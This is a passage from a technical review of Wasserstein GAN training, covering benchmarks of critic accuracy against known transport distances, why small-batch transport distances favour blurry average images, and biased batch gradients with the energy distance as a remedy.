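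and the generator trains to output $x + \eta V(x)$ where it used to output $x$, with a small step size $\eta$. This direction is the one in which the Sinkhorn divergence falls fastest. The method is therefore a close relative of the critic-free runs by Stanczuk and colleagues, whose faces were blurry at every smoothing level.

The two differ in several ways. W-Flow uses the squared distance as its cost, and its networks are much larger. Han and colleagues also say that the separate batches for the second plan, and a technique that strengthens the direction of movement, were essential at large scale. The space in which a method compares images could matter as well. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) trains a one-step generator on the Sinkhorn divergence between learned features. It also argues that gradients are noisy and unreliable when the matching between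 batches strays from the ideal matching between the full distributions. W-Flow shows that exact transport between batches can produce excellent images, but nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which of them prevents the blur.

A follow-up to W-Flow is itself a kind of swap experiment. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Unbalanced W-Flow*, asked how far the directions from a batch stray from those that the full distributions would give. They proved that even if the solver makes no error at all on the batch, the mean squared error of the directions is at least

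$$\frac{1}{B}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[\mathrm{Cov}(Y) + \mathrm{Cov}(X) + \mathrm{Cov}(V(X))\right]$$

for batches of size $B$, where $Y$ is a real sample and $X$ a generated one. Suppose a generator already makes cats and dogs in the right proportions, but a batch happens to contain 34 real cats and 30 real dogs, against 30 generated cats and 34 generated dogs. Exact transport has to use every sample, so it sends four perfectly good dogs towards cats.

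Jeon and colleagues therefore replaced exact matching with a soft penalty, so the plan can leave some mass unmatched when the only available partner is far away. The new plan solves the original batch problem less faithfully, but training with it produced better images than W-Flow on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with the same training budget. Their theory does not guarantee this improvement, because it compares each method only with its own ideal directions. The pattern of gains does fit their explanation, since the gains were largest when the generator trained without class labels, where the mix of subjects varies most from batch to batch, and smaller when each image came with its class.

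## Tests of critics against distances that are known exactly

While a generator trains, its distribution changes at every step, and the true distance that the critic should estimate is unknown. Researchers can measure a critic's error directly by testing it on a fixed pair of distributions whose exact distance they can compute by other means. With a suitable pair, they can also check the critic's gradient.

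### Two fixed sets of images

Stanczuk and colleagues ran such a test on the gradient-penalty critic with two sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Because both sets are finite, a linear program gives the exact Wasserstein-1 distance between them, which was 41.21. They trained the critic as in a GAN, on random batches of 64 images from each set, but kept both sets fixed. Over 300,000 updates, it saw each image about 1,900 times. After training, they averaged its scores over each full set and took the difference as its estimate of the distance.

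This difference is not directly comparable with 41.21, because a penalised critic can be steeper than the Lipschitz constraint allows, which inflates its estimate. Stanczuk and colleagues therefore divided the difference by the steepest slope they found:

$$\hat{W} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{y}[f(y)]}{\hat{L}}, \qquad \hat{L} = \max_{\hat{x}} \|\nabla f(\hat{x})\|,$$

where $\hat{x}$ ranges over points on the lines between images of the two sets. The critic may be steeper still somewhere else, in which case the correct divisor would be larger and the estimate smaller.

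Stanczuk and colleagues found that the normalised estimate was about a tenth of the true distance. It stayed far too low when they varied the penalty weight, the batch size, the learning rate and the network. In GAN training a critic typically gets ten updates or fewer before the generator changes, so they concluded that an accurate estimate during training is unrealistic.

This result is weaker evidence against the critic's gradient than it seems, because the estimate is divided by the critic's steepest slope, so one steep spot anywhere shrinks the whole estimate. In the earlier example of four points on a line, the real points are at 0 and 1, the generated points are at 2 and 3, and the distance is 2. Suppose the critic is $f(x) = -x$, except for a stretch of length 0.01 near 1.4 where it falls ten times as steeply. The difference of means is 2.09, which is nearly right, but dividing by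 the steepest slope, 10, gives 0.209, about a tenth of the true distance. The slope at both generated points is still -1, the correct value.

The target of 41.21 is also somewhat suspect, for the same reason as in the tests by Mallasto and colleagues on split collections. If both sets are ordinary samples of CIFAR-10, a critic can approach 41.21 only by memorising which image belongs to which set.

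Stanczuk and colleagues also tracked the estimate during training, on a two-dimensional mixture of eight clusters. In two dimensions, samples of 1,000 points from each distribution approximate the distributional distance well, so they could compare it with the normalised loss at every step. By the end of training, the distance was 6.92 times the normalised loss. Both numbers were small by then, and some of the measured distance may have been sampling noise. Still, the test shows that high dimension is not the only cause of inaccurate estimates.

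### Pairs with a known gradient

The generator uses only the critic's slope, but a test on finite sets of images can't check that slope because there may be no single correct value. For example, with one generated point at 0 and one real point at 1, the critics $f(x) = x$ and $f(x) = \max(x, 0)$ are both optimal. The first has slope 1 at the generated point, but the second has a kink there, so its slope is undefined.

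Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, solved this problem by choosing a critic first and then constructing two distributions for which it is optimal.

The construction starts with a function $u$ that satisfies the Lipschitz constraint. Some straight segments run in a direction in which $u$ falls by exactly one unit per unit of distance, the steepest descent the constraint permits. These segments are the rays of $u$. Now take each real sample $x$ and slide it some way down its own ray to a new position $T(x)$. The new positions form the second distribution, which plays the part of the generator's output. Along a ray the drop in $u$ equals the distance travelled, so

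$$W_1 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[u(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[u(T(x))] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\|x - T(x)\| \;\ge\; W_1.$$

The first inequality holds because $u$ is a permitted critic, and no permitted critic can give an estimate above the distance. The second holds because sliding along the rays is a transport plan, and no plan can have an average movement smaller than the distance. All the quantities are therefore equal, so $u$ is an optimal critic and the average slide length is the exact distance. If the real distribution is continuous and every sample moves, all optimal critics have the same gradient at the generated samples, so there is a single correct gradient to compare with.

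For $u$, Korotin and colleagues used the lowest of several cones:

$$u(x) = \min_n \{\|x - a_n\| + b_n\}.$$

Each cone has its tip at a point $a_n$ and rises with slope 1 in every direction. A ray runs outwards from a tip until another cone becomes the lowest, and a short formula gives its end points. The slide moves a sample from a fraction $t$ of the way along its ray to a fraction $t^p$, for some power $p$ above 1, which brings it closer to the tip.

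On a line with one cone at 0, $u(x) = |x|$. If the real samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $p = 8$, each sample $x$ moves to $x^8$, so the sample at 0.5 moves to about 0.004. The samples move an average of $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{9} = \tfrac{7}{18}$, which is the exact distance between the real and generated distributions. The correct slope at every generated sample is 1.

Korotin and colleagues built two families of pairs this way. In the first, the real samples fill a cube evenly, in 2 to 128 dimensions, with 4 to 256 cones. For the second, they took pictures from generators already trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, added a little noise to make the distribution continuous, and moved each picture towards the tip of a cone, using either 1 cone or 16. The tips are images of random pixel values, so moving towards one mixes a noise pattern into the picture. The critic then has to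 tell clean pictures from degraded ones, as in a GAN.

### A wrong distance with the right direction

Korotin and colleagues scored a critic's gradient by its cosine with the true gradient over 8,192 samples. A cosine of 1 means that the directions match, 0 means that they are unrelated, and a negative value means that the critic tends to push samples the wrong way. The cosine doesn't depend on the gradient's length, but a separate squared error does.

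They tested most of the critics that appeared in the swap experiments and several others. The one-sided penalty punishes only slopes above 1. The smoothed dual trains separate networks for the two functions of the general dual form and penalises pairs that break its constraint. The mover method is a relative of the c-transform, in which a second network searches for the minimising image, so the search isn't limited to the batch. The reversed mover learns a map from generated images to real ones and takes the direction of that map as its gradient. The last entry, exact batch transport, has no critic network and solves the transport problem directly on 4,096 samples from each side. These are the results for the image pairs with 16 cones:

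| Method | Cosine, CIFAR-10 | Estimate, CIFAR-10 (true distance 18.82) | Cosine, CelebA | Estimate, CelebA (true distance 29.78) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 0.33 | far above 100 | 0.48 | far above 100 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.92 | 36.16 | 0.92 | 64.38 |
| One-sided penalty | 0.92 | 36.75 | 0.92 | 66.01 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.35 | 13.26 | 0.42 | 78.77 |
| Smoothed dual | 0.36 | 5.54 | 0.11 | 3.15 |
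| Batch c-transform | 0.38 | 4.21 | 0.14 | 2.60 |
| c-transform variant of Kwon and colleagues | 0.09 | 24.36 | 0.01 | 51.05 |
| Mover | 0.46 | far above 100 | 0.20 | far above 100 |
| Reversed mover | 0.91 | 23.46 | 0.92 | 41.24 |
| Exact batch transport | 0.55 | 25.34 | 0.25 | 53.54 |

No method came within 20% of the true distance on either pair. The gradient penalty's estimates were about twice the correct value, but its gradients pointed close to the correct direction. On the pairs with a single cone, their cosine similarities with the true gradients were even higher, at 0.94 and 0.96, although on CelebA the method estimated a distance of 212.07 when the true value was 58.24.

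The penalised critic was roughly a scaled-up copy of the correct one. The true gradient has length 1, so if $g$ is the typical length of the critic's gradient and $c$ is its cosine with the true gradient, the squared error in the gradient equals $g^2 - 2gc + 1$. Solving for $g$ with the published numbers for the four image pairs gives lengths of about 2.2, 2.0, 3.7 and 2.3. These are close to the factors by which the critic overestimated the distance, which were 2.2, 1.9, 3.6 and 2.2, and the gradient's directions were nearly correct. For a generator, this error amounts to a larger step size, which the common optimisers largely cancel because they rescale gradients.

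The reversed mover had the most accurate gradient, in both length and direction, with squared errors of 0.16 or less on every image pair. But its distance estimate, which comes from a separate network, was 35% too low on CelebA with one cone.

The cube pairs were harder for the gradient penalty once $u$ became complicated. In 64 dimensions, its cosine was 0.92 with 4 cones, 0.61 with 64 and 0.53 with 256. Its distance estimate also worsened, from 1.38 against a true distance of 1.41 with 4 cones to 0.81 against 1.32 with 64. Some methods therefore measure the distance well on some problems, but none of them provides a way to tell whether its estimate is accurate on a new problem.

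The high cosines on images come with qualifications. Korotin and colleagues trained each critic until its cosine with the true gradient stopped improving, which is possible only when the true gradient is known. The penalised critic had 20,000 updates on a fixed image pair, whereas in a GAN it would have about five between generator steps. They report a single run of each method, though they say repeated runs mostly showed the same pattern. The errors in the images are also artificial. Every degraded picture contains one of at most 16 noise patterns, so a good part of a critic's cosine could come just from learning to subtract them. A real generator makes subtler mistakes, such as a misplaced eye. Korotin and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their pairs reflect the conditions in which people use these critics.

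The cosine also does not predict which critics work in practice. On CIFAR-10, the cosine was about 0.35 for spectral normalisation and about 0.92 for the gradient penalty. But when Pinetz and colleagues trained generators on CIFAR-10, the two methods had almost identical scores for image quality. The comparison is loose because the studies used different networks and settings, but it suggests that a generator can learn well from a gradient that only roughly agrees with the transport gradient.

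### When batch methods point the wrong way

The batch c-transform was the best estimator of the batch distance in the swap experiments. On the cube pairs it gave good gradients in a few dimensions and harmful ones in many. The results for 4 cones show the change, with exact batch transport for comparison:

| Dimensions | Cosine, gradient penalty | Cosine, batch c-transform | Cosine, exact batch transport | Distance from exact batch transport | True distance |
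|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 1.43 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 4.13 | 1.94 |
| 64 | 0.92 | −0.53 | −0.28 | 12.01 | 1.41 |

Korotin and colleagues attribute the c-transform's failure to taking the minimum over a batch, when the formula requires it over all possible samples. That explains a poor gradient but not a negative cosine, which means that samples would move away from where they should go.

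The geometry of the pairs probably explains why the cosine is negative. In 64 dimensions, a generated sample needs to move only about 1.4 units, away from the tip of its cone, but the closest available partners in the batch are about 12 units away. From most places in a cube, the direction to a distant sample points back towards the middle, while the correct direction, away from a randomly placed tip, points outwards more often than not. If the partner were a random real sample, the cosine would be about −0.5, close to the c-transform critic's value.

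On the image pairs, the c-transform's cosines were positive, between 0.14 and 0.59. Korotin and colleagues suspect that images are easier because they lie close to a low-dimensional surface within the space of all pixel values, which has thousands of dimensions. The distances fit this explanation. With one cone on CIFAR-10, exact batch transport gave 31.16 where the true distance was 29.66, so a typical partner was hardly further away than the correct destination, and the cosine was 0.78. Batch transport's gradient became less accurate as its distance estimate did, with the cosine falling to 0.64 when the estimate was 13% too high, 0.55 at 35% and 0.25 at 80%.

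The c-transform's very low distance estimates on images, such as 2.60 for a distance of 29.78, are consistent with its success in the swap experiments because the estimates were computed differently. In the swap experiments, Mallasto and colleagues used the c-transform formula, which includes the pixel distances within the batch. To get the low estimates, Korotin and colleagues took the trained network and computed the ordinary difference of mean scores. A network can therefore give good estimates when used in the c-transform formula and still be a poor critic on its own.

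The variant by Kwon and colleagues is the most extreme case of a critic that estimates the distance usefully but gets the gradient wrong. On the image pairs with 16 cones, its gradient was almost unrelated to the true one and far too large. Korotin and colleagues call its distance estimates on CelebA meaningful, which is generous, since it estimated 51.05 when the true distance was 29.78. On CIFAR-10, its estimates were better than most, at 19% too high with one cone and 29% too high with 16.

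Part of the reason may be that the variant enforces the Lipschitz constraint only between the samples in a batch. This controls the critic's average slope from one sample to another, which is enough for the distance estimate, but the critic could still be very steep for a tiny stretch right at a sample without changing the compared scores by much. The gradient penalty acts on the slope itself, at points between the samples.

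But Kwon and colleagues trained generators with this method and found images about as good as those from the gradient penalty. That should hardly be possible if the benchmark's near-zero cosines carried over to real training. Either the critic is much more accurate on a real generator's output than on pictures mixed with noise, or a generator can learn from a gradient that looks nearly useless when measured in pixels. An earlier benchmark, which did train generators, offers some evidence for the second possibility.

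### Generators trained with accurate and inaccurate solvers

Korotin, Genevay and colleagues (2021), in *Do Neural Optimal Transport Solvers Work?*, studied the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on the squared distance each sample moves. Here the gradient of the optimal critic at a generated sample is the displacement between the sample and its destination, so it gives the generator both the distance and the direction to move the sample.

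A theorem by Yann Brenier makes it easy to construct pairs of distributions whose exact distance is known. It says that the gradient of any convex function is an optimal transport map from a continuous distribution to the distribution the map produces. Korotin and colleagues therefore passed samples through the gradients of networks that are convex by design. They made pairs from Gaussian mixtures in up to 256 dimensions and from CelebA faces. In each pair of face distributions, one had the quality of a finished generator's output and the other imitated an early, middle or late stage of training.

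Each map's score is its squared error as a percentage of the variance of the target distribution. A perfect map scores 0, and a map that sends every image to the average face scores 100. On faces from the early stage, the reversed mover scored 1.4 and a solver built from convex networks scored 1.7. A method called QC scored 94.7, far worse than the 31.2 for leaving every image unchanged, and its score rose well above 100 on the later stages. QC's gradients had cosines of 0.17, −0.01 and 0.05 with the true gradients.

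QC, by Liu, Gu and Samaras, trains a network to reproduce the exact scores for each pair of batches, as their two-step critic does.

The batch c-transform had a cosine of 0.93 on the mixtures in 256 dimensions, but only 0.28, −0.08 and −0.14 on the three stages of faces. In the Wasserstein-1 benchmark, it did better on images than on mixtures. The length of the true moves could again be responsible. On the mixtures, the samples had to move far. On the faces, the error of leaving the images unchanged fell from 31.2 to 4.26 and then 2.06 over the three stages, so the true moves became very short, while the partners in a batch were no closer than before. If the same happens in GAN training, batch methods stop giving the right direction just as the generator becomes good.

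Korotin and colleagues then trained a generator on CelebA with each of the more promising solvers, and also with QC because it had a reputation for producing good images. They used the same generator architecture each time and alternated generator updates with solver updates.

| Solver | Map error on the benchmark, early to late faces | Cosine | Generated faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| QC | 94.7, then far above 100 | 0.17 to −0.01 | strong |
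| Mover | 2.2 to 0.53 | 0.98 to 0.87 | blurry |
| Reversed mover | 1.4 to 0.22 | 0.99 to 0.94 | blurry |
| Convex networks | 1.7 to 0.25 | 0.99 to 0.93 | worst |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Korotin and colleagues suspect that QC works because in practice it minimises some other measure of difference between the distributions, but they do not identify that measure.

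The cosine may also understate how useful QC's gradient is. The chain rule multiplies the critic's gradient by the matrix $J_\theta(z)^\top$, which discards every component that no change in the generator's weights could produce. Two gradients that are nearly perpendicular over 12,288 pixel values might agree much better after this multiplication. Neither benchmark measured the multiplied gradient, which is the one that updates the generator.

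The accurate solvers may have produced poor images for reasons other than their accuracy, and those reasons differ from solver to solver. Convex networks are ill suited to images, and Korotin and colleagues blame that architecture for the worst result. Because the other solvers used ordinary convolutional networks, the worst result provides almost no evidence about how accuracy affects image quality.

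The mover was accurate on the benchmark but not during GAN training. When a generator matches the data, the correct map leaves its images unchanged, but the mover's map still changed them substantially. Korotin and colleagues call this problem gradient deviation. A network can closely approximate the optimal critic's values while its gradient, which the training objective doesn't constrain directly, is far off. They think the problem was mild on the benchmark because those distributions spread over the whole space, whereas real and generated images occupy thin surfaces within it. The mover's blurry faces therefore came from an inaccurate gradient, as the original Wasserstein GAN theory would predict.

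That leaves the reversed mover as the only clear case of an accurate solver with a poor generator. It avoided gradient deviation, but the generator trained with it still produced blurry faces. When Korotin and colleagues passed these faces through the solver's transport map, the images became much better, comparable to QC's. The solver had therefore learned improvements that the generator had not. The training procedure may be the cause, because adding a mover to a GAN creates three nested optimisation problems instead of two. Korotin and colleagues report that training was unstable and often diverged, and that better settings than theirs may exist.

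## Why blurry averages score better than real samples on small batches

The exact transport distance between batches can be lower for a blurry generator than for a perfect one. Suppose the real data lie at the four corners of a square, the points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$, with equal probability, and each batch holds a single sample. One generator matches the data distribution perfectly and outputs a random corner each time. Another always outputs the centre, $(0,0)$, which is the average of the data but resembles none of it.

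The copying generator's sample lands on the same corner as the real sample a quarter of the time. Half the time it lands on a neighbouring corner, 2 away, and a quarter of the time on the opposite corner, $2\sqrt{2} \approx 2.83$ away. Its expected batch distance is

$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 + \tfrac14 \cdot 2\sqrt{2} \approx 1.71.$$

The centre is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ from every corner, so its batch distance is always 1.41. Training on the batch distance would therefore pull a perfect generator away from the data. The distributional distance is 0 for the copying generator and 1.41 for the centre, which reverses the ranking.

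With batches of one, something similar happens on any data. The batch distance is then the average distance between a random real sample and a random generated one, and the generator minimizes it by always outputting the geometric median, the point with the least average distance to the data. On a line, this is the ordinary median, the case Kwon and colleagues proved.

Larger batches help because transport can pair samples that lie close together. The table also includes a third generator, which outputs the points halfway between the centre and each corner.

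| Generator | Distributional distance | Batch distance, one sample | Batch distance, two samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the corners | 0 | 1.71 | 1.36 |
| Halfway points | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Always the centre | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

With two samples per batch, copying real samples already scores better than the centre, but the halfway points score better than both. The pull towards the average has weakened but not disappeared.

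The average has this advantage because it is closer to the data than the data points are to each other. For two independent real samples $X$ and $X'$ with mean $\mu$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|X - X'\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-\mu\|^2.$$

Two random real samples are therefore $\sqrt{2}$ times as far apart, in root-mean-square distance, as a real sample is from the mean. This holds for any data in any number of dimensions. Real samples can score better than the mean only if matching within a batch produces pairs close enough to offset this factor, and such pairs become very rare as the number of dimensions grows.

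### How many samples a batch would need

Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, studied how quickly a random sample comes to resemble the distribution it was drawn from. For data spread over $d > 2$ dimensions, the expected Wasserstein-1 distance between the distribution and $n$ samples from it shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/d}$, a rate Dudley had found in 1968. This is because putting a sample within $\varepsilon$ of every point in a $d$-dimensional unit cube takes roughly $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ samples, so $n$ samples leave gaps of about $n^{-1/d}$.

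Halving the error takes 8 times as many samples in 3 dimensions and $2^{20}$ (about a million) times as many in 20 dimensions.

Weed and Bach proved that the rate depends on the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the data vary, and not on the number of pixel values, which runs to thousands even for a small photograph. Pope and others estimated in 2021 that the intrinsic dimension is around 20 for collections such as CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Weed and Bach also proved that the lower limit on the error applies to any set of $n$ points, however carefully chosen, so picking better points cannot improve the rate. A batch is a poor substitute for the full distribution mainly because it has so few points.

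Stanczuk and colleagues simulated the problem with a standard normal distribution in 20 dimensions. They drew pairs of batches from it, with 10 to 10,000 samples per batch, and computed the exact distance between the batches in each pair. The distance between a distribution and itself is zero, but the average distance between batches was still far from zero at 10,000 samples. The averages fell on a straight line on logarithmic axes. Extending the line suggested that an error of 0.1 would require more than $10^{20}$ samples, and an error of 0.01 more than $10^{40}$.

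These two figures are extrapolated from batches at least sixteen orders of magnitude smaller, so they show only that the number of samples needed is too large to be practical. The gap between them agrees with the theory, since at a rate of $n^{-1/20}$ a tenfold cut in the error takes $10^{20}$ times as many samples.

A bell curve may overstate how slowly the error falls for images. Weed and Bach showed that the error can fall much faster at first when data have different structure at different scales. If photographs form tight clusters, for example, a few samples are enough to find the clusters, and the error falls slowly only once further samples have to fill in the detail of each one. In tests on real images by Mallasto and colleagues, though, the distance between two sets of CelebA faces fell only from roughly 50 to 43 when the sets grew from 64 images to 512.

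An optimal critic for the full distributions would avoid the problem. The error from averaging its scores over a batch of $n$ samples shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ in any number of dimensions, so quadrupling the batch size halves it. But Stanczuk and colleagues point out that finding such a critic already requires the enormous sample.

### Average faces against real faces

To test whether the corner example also holds for photographs, Stanczuk and colleagues prepared three fixed batches for CelebA. The first contained real faces, and the second contained copies of the average face. For the third, they divided the dataset into as many clusters as there were images in the batch and used the centre of each cluster. They then averaged the exact distance from each fixed batch to 100 fresh batches of real faces.

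| Prepared batch | Average distance to a batch of real faces |
|---|---|
| Real faces | 50.67 |
| The average face, repeated | 47.91 |
| Cluster centres | 39.44 |

The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ explains the first two rows. If a typical face is about 48 from the average face, two unrelated faces are roughly 68 apart. The best pairing within a batch reduces this distance to 51, which is still more than 48.

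A generator can output the average face every time, whatever its noise input, so it can achieve the score of 47.91. It could not consistently achieve 39.44, because that batch contains every cluster centre exactly once and a generator draws each sample independently. If it drew random centres, its batches would repeat some and miss others, and would score worse on average. The comparison shows that a perfect generator does not minimise the batch distance on faces, but it doesn't show which generator does.

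Stanczuk and colleagues also found that, for Gaussian distributions, the repeated mean scored better than real samples above about 15 dimensions. This threshold depends on the batch size because real samples have closer matches in a larger batch, while the mean's score stays the same. At the rate $n^{-1/d}$, the batch size real samples need to beat the mean grows exponentially with the dimension.

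For faces, this batch size may be practical. Mallasto and colleagues measured a distance of 43 between sets of 512 real faces, which is below the average face's 47.91, although the comparison assumes that both research groups scaled their images the same way. Real faces would probably still score worse than cluster centres, since a larger batch can also include more centres.

Pinetz and colleagues found the same reversal on CIFAR-10. They trained a generator with the Sinkhorn algorithm on batches of 1,000, using the Euclidean distance between pixels. Its blurry images were at a distance of about 16 from the real ones, while two samples of real images were more than 20 apart. The blurry images therefore scored better than real ones on the measure the generator was trained to minimise. The researchers had constructed the blurry batches themselves in the CelebA comparison, but here the generator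 learned to produce blurry images during training.

### Why cluster centres do so well

Stanczuk and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the low score of the cluster centres. Their clustering method, geometric k-medians, chooses $k$ centres to minimise the total distance from the data points to their nearest centres. Each centre is the geometric median of its cluster. The better-known k-means method minimises squared distances instead, which makes each centre an ordinary average.

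Let $\rho$ be the distribution that gives equal weight to each of $N$ data points. By the theorem, the distribution on $k$ points closest to $\rho$ in Wasserstein-1 distance places its points at the geometric k-medians and weights each centre by the share of the data in its cluster. Canas and Rosasco had found the corresponding link between k-means and the Wasserstein-2 distance in 2012.

The proof is short. Take any set $S$ of $k$ points and any distribution $\mu$ on them. A transport plan has to carry every data point to some point in $S$, and it can't do better than the nearest one, so

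$$W_1(\rho, \mu) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{s \in S}\|x_i - s\|.$$

Sending every data point to its nearest point in $S$ achieves this bound, provided the weight of each point in $S$ equals the share of the data sent to it. The smallest distance possible with $S$ is therefore the average distance from the data to the nearest point in $S$. The $S$ that minimizes this average is, by definition, the geometric k-medians of the data.

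A cluster centre computed from many faces looks like a blend of them. Stanczuk and colleagues compared such centres with the output of a generator trained with the c-transform and found the two very similar. They judged this by eye, but it fits the theorem well. A method that accurately minimises the distance between small batches should end up near the few points that best summarise the data, which for faces are blends.

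But the theorem does not describe training exactly, partly because a batch of $k$ images gives each image weight $1/k$, while the k-medians have unequal weights. With $k = 2$ in the corner example, the best distribution puts a quarter of its mass on one corner and three quarters on a point among the other three, which gives a distance of 0.97. With two equally weighted points, the distance can't go below 1.

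In *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?*, Elnekave and Weiss (2025) proved a version with equal weights. Their generator chooses from a fixed list of $M$ noise vectors, so it can make only $M$ different images. If there are also $M$ training images, the best it can do is copy them, which brings the distance to zero. If there are $N > M$ training images, every generated image at any local minimum is a blend of at least $N/M$ of them.

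The number $N/M$ comes from counting mass. A generated image has weight $1/M$, and no training image can absorb more than $1/N$ of it, so the transport plan must give it at least $N/M$ partners. Setting the derivative of the distance to zero then places the generated image $x$ at a weighted average of its partners $y_j$,

$$x = \sum_j w_j\, y_j, \qquad w_j \propto \frac{\pi_j}{\|x - y_j\|},$$

where $\pi_j$ is the mass that $x$ exchanges with $y_j$. The derivative does not exist when $x$ coincides with one of its partners, and the proof passes over that case. It can happen, since the geometric median of three points almost in a line is the middle one. With many partners spread over thousands of pixel dimensions it is unlikely.

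Elnekave and Weiss tried this on 70,000 face photographs with $M = 10{,}000$, so when the distance is minimized, each generated image must blend at least seven photographs. Their algorithm, OT-Means, alternates between computing the best transport plan and moving every generated image to the geometric median of the photographs matched to it. The resulting faces were blurred and had an exact distance of 7,690 from the training set. A GAN limited to the same number of images made sharp, realistic faces at a distance of 18,200, more than twice as far.

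Both distances are between complete sets, so they don't depend on random batches. Blur can therefore be the better solution even without sampling noise when the generator has too few images to cover the data.

The theorem also differs from training in that it compares the whole dataset with one fixed set of points, whereas the generator's loss in training is the average $W_1$ between a fresh random batch of real images and an independent batch of generated ones. Stanczuk and colleagues leave open whether a similar theorem holds for pairs of random batches. The corner example suggests that any such result would be less extreme. The best generator there collapses to a single point with batches of one, but with batches of two it produces the halfway points, which keep all four corners distinguishable.

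### Biased gradients

A generator takes many small steps, each based on a different batch. In *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) showed that the errors in the batch gradients do not cancel out over time, even when the data are coin flips. Small batches can therefore harm the generator.

Suppose a real coin lands heads with probability $p$, and a model of it produces heads with probability $q$. Counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, the Wasserstein-1 distance between them is $|q-p|$. Its gradient is $+1$ when $q$ is too high and $-1$ when $q$ is too low. In training, $p$ is unknown, so the program replaces it with the fraction $\hat{p}$ of heads in $m$ flips. The average gradient is then

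$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial q}\,|q-\hat{p}|\right] = 2\Pr(\hat{p} < q) - 1.$$

With a single flip, $\hat{p}$ is either 0 or 1, and the average gradient is $1 - 2p$ whatever the value of $q$. For a coin with $p = 0.6$, this is $-0.2$, so training raises $q$ until the model produces only heads. With six flips, $q$ settles at $2/3$ because the average gradient changes sign at the median of $\hat{p}$, whereas the correct answer is its mean, $0.6$. With five flips of a coin that has $p = 0.9$, $q$ again ends at 1.

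The model stops producing tails whenever more than half of all batches contain only heads, which happens when the probability of heads, $p$, exceeds $(1/2)^{1/m}$ for batches of size $m$. For batches of 64, the threshold is about 98.9%. If a visual feature behaved like a coin, one that appears in 1% of the photographs would vanish from the generator's output, but the distance between the real and generated distributions would be only 0.01.

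Larger batches reduce the bias but don't always remove it. Bellemare and colleagues proved that for any fixed pair of distributions on a line, under mild conditions, the batch gradient approaches the true one as $m$ grows. But for every $m$ there is some pair of coins for which the average batch gradient is wrong by at least $2e^{-2} \approx 0.27$, when the true gradient has size 1. The bias is this large when the model is already close to correct. For a fair coin, it is at least 1/6 when $q$ is above $p$ by less than about $0.35/\sqrt{m}$. Batch gradients are therefore least reliable late in training, when the generator needs only small corrections.

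The bias applies directly to methods that solve the transport problem from scratch for each batch, as c-transform and Sinkhorn training do. Bellemare and colleagues conjectured that it also affects an ordinary Wasserstein GAN with a fixed number of samples per step. They treat the critic as if it were optimised on those samples alone, but a real critic keeps its weights from one batch to the next.

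An experiment by Elnekave and Weiss suggests that small batches are much less of a problem when the generator follows a critic trained over many of them than when it follows the exact solution for each one. They trained an ordinary Wasserstein GAN with a fully connected critic on 1,000 images, using batches of 64 and a generator that could make 1,000 images. The generator never saw the training images directly, but it learned to copy them, which minimises the distance between the full sets. Minimising the distance between batches of 64 should have produced blends instead.

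### Subtracting the distances within each distribution

The remedy that Bellemare and colleagues proposed takes account of how spread out each distribution is. The energy distance between real data and generated data is

$$\mathcal{E} = 2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\| - \mathbb{E}\|X-X'\| - \mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|,$$

where $X$ and $X'$ are independent real samples, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent generated ones. The first term alone, without the 2, is the batch distance for batches of one. The second does not depend on the generator. The third rewards the generator for variety, which offsets the advantage of the average.

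In the corner example, the copying generator has an energy distance of $2(1.71) - 1.71 - 1.71 = 0$. For the centre generator, the third term is zero because all its samples are identical, so its energy distance is $2(1.41) - 1.71 = 1.12$. The halfway generator has an energy distance of 0.43. The three generators are now in the right order, although each distance in the formula is between only two samples.

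The coin example shows why the energy distance's gradients are also correct on average. The distance is $2(q-p)^2$, and its gradient is $4(q-p)$. Since the gradient is linear in $p$, replacing $p$ with the noisy fraction $\hat{p}$ gives the correct gradient on average for any number of flips. The Wasserstein gradient is only the sign of $q - p$, and averaging the signs computed from noisy batches does not give that sign.

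For numbers on a line, half the energy distance is called the Cramér distance. Bellemare and colleagues tested it on a network that predicts the year a song was written from 90 measurements of the recording. The network outputs a probability for each year. Training on the Cramér distance gave the most accurate predictions. It also gave a lower Wasserstein loss on test songs than training on the sample Wasserstein loss, which is a biased objective.

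Their image experiments test the remedy only in combination with a learned critic. The Cramér GAN uses a critic network to turn each image into 256 numbers, then computes the energy distance between these learned features. The critic is trained to increase that distance, under a gradient penalty, while the generator is trained to reduce it.

Bellemare and colleagues had the Cramér GAN and a Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty fill in the right half of CelebA faces from the left half. The Wasserstein GAN produced almost the same completion every time, while the Cramér GAN varied the hairstyles, accessories and backgrounds. They suggest that biased gradients caused the Wasserstein GAN's lack of variety, by the same mechanism that makes the coin model produce only heads. That is plausible, but the two models also differed in their critics and losses. The Cramér GAN improved further when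 its feature network was updated more often per generator step, which indicates that the learned features contributed to the result.

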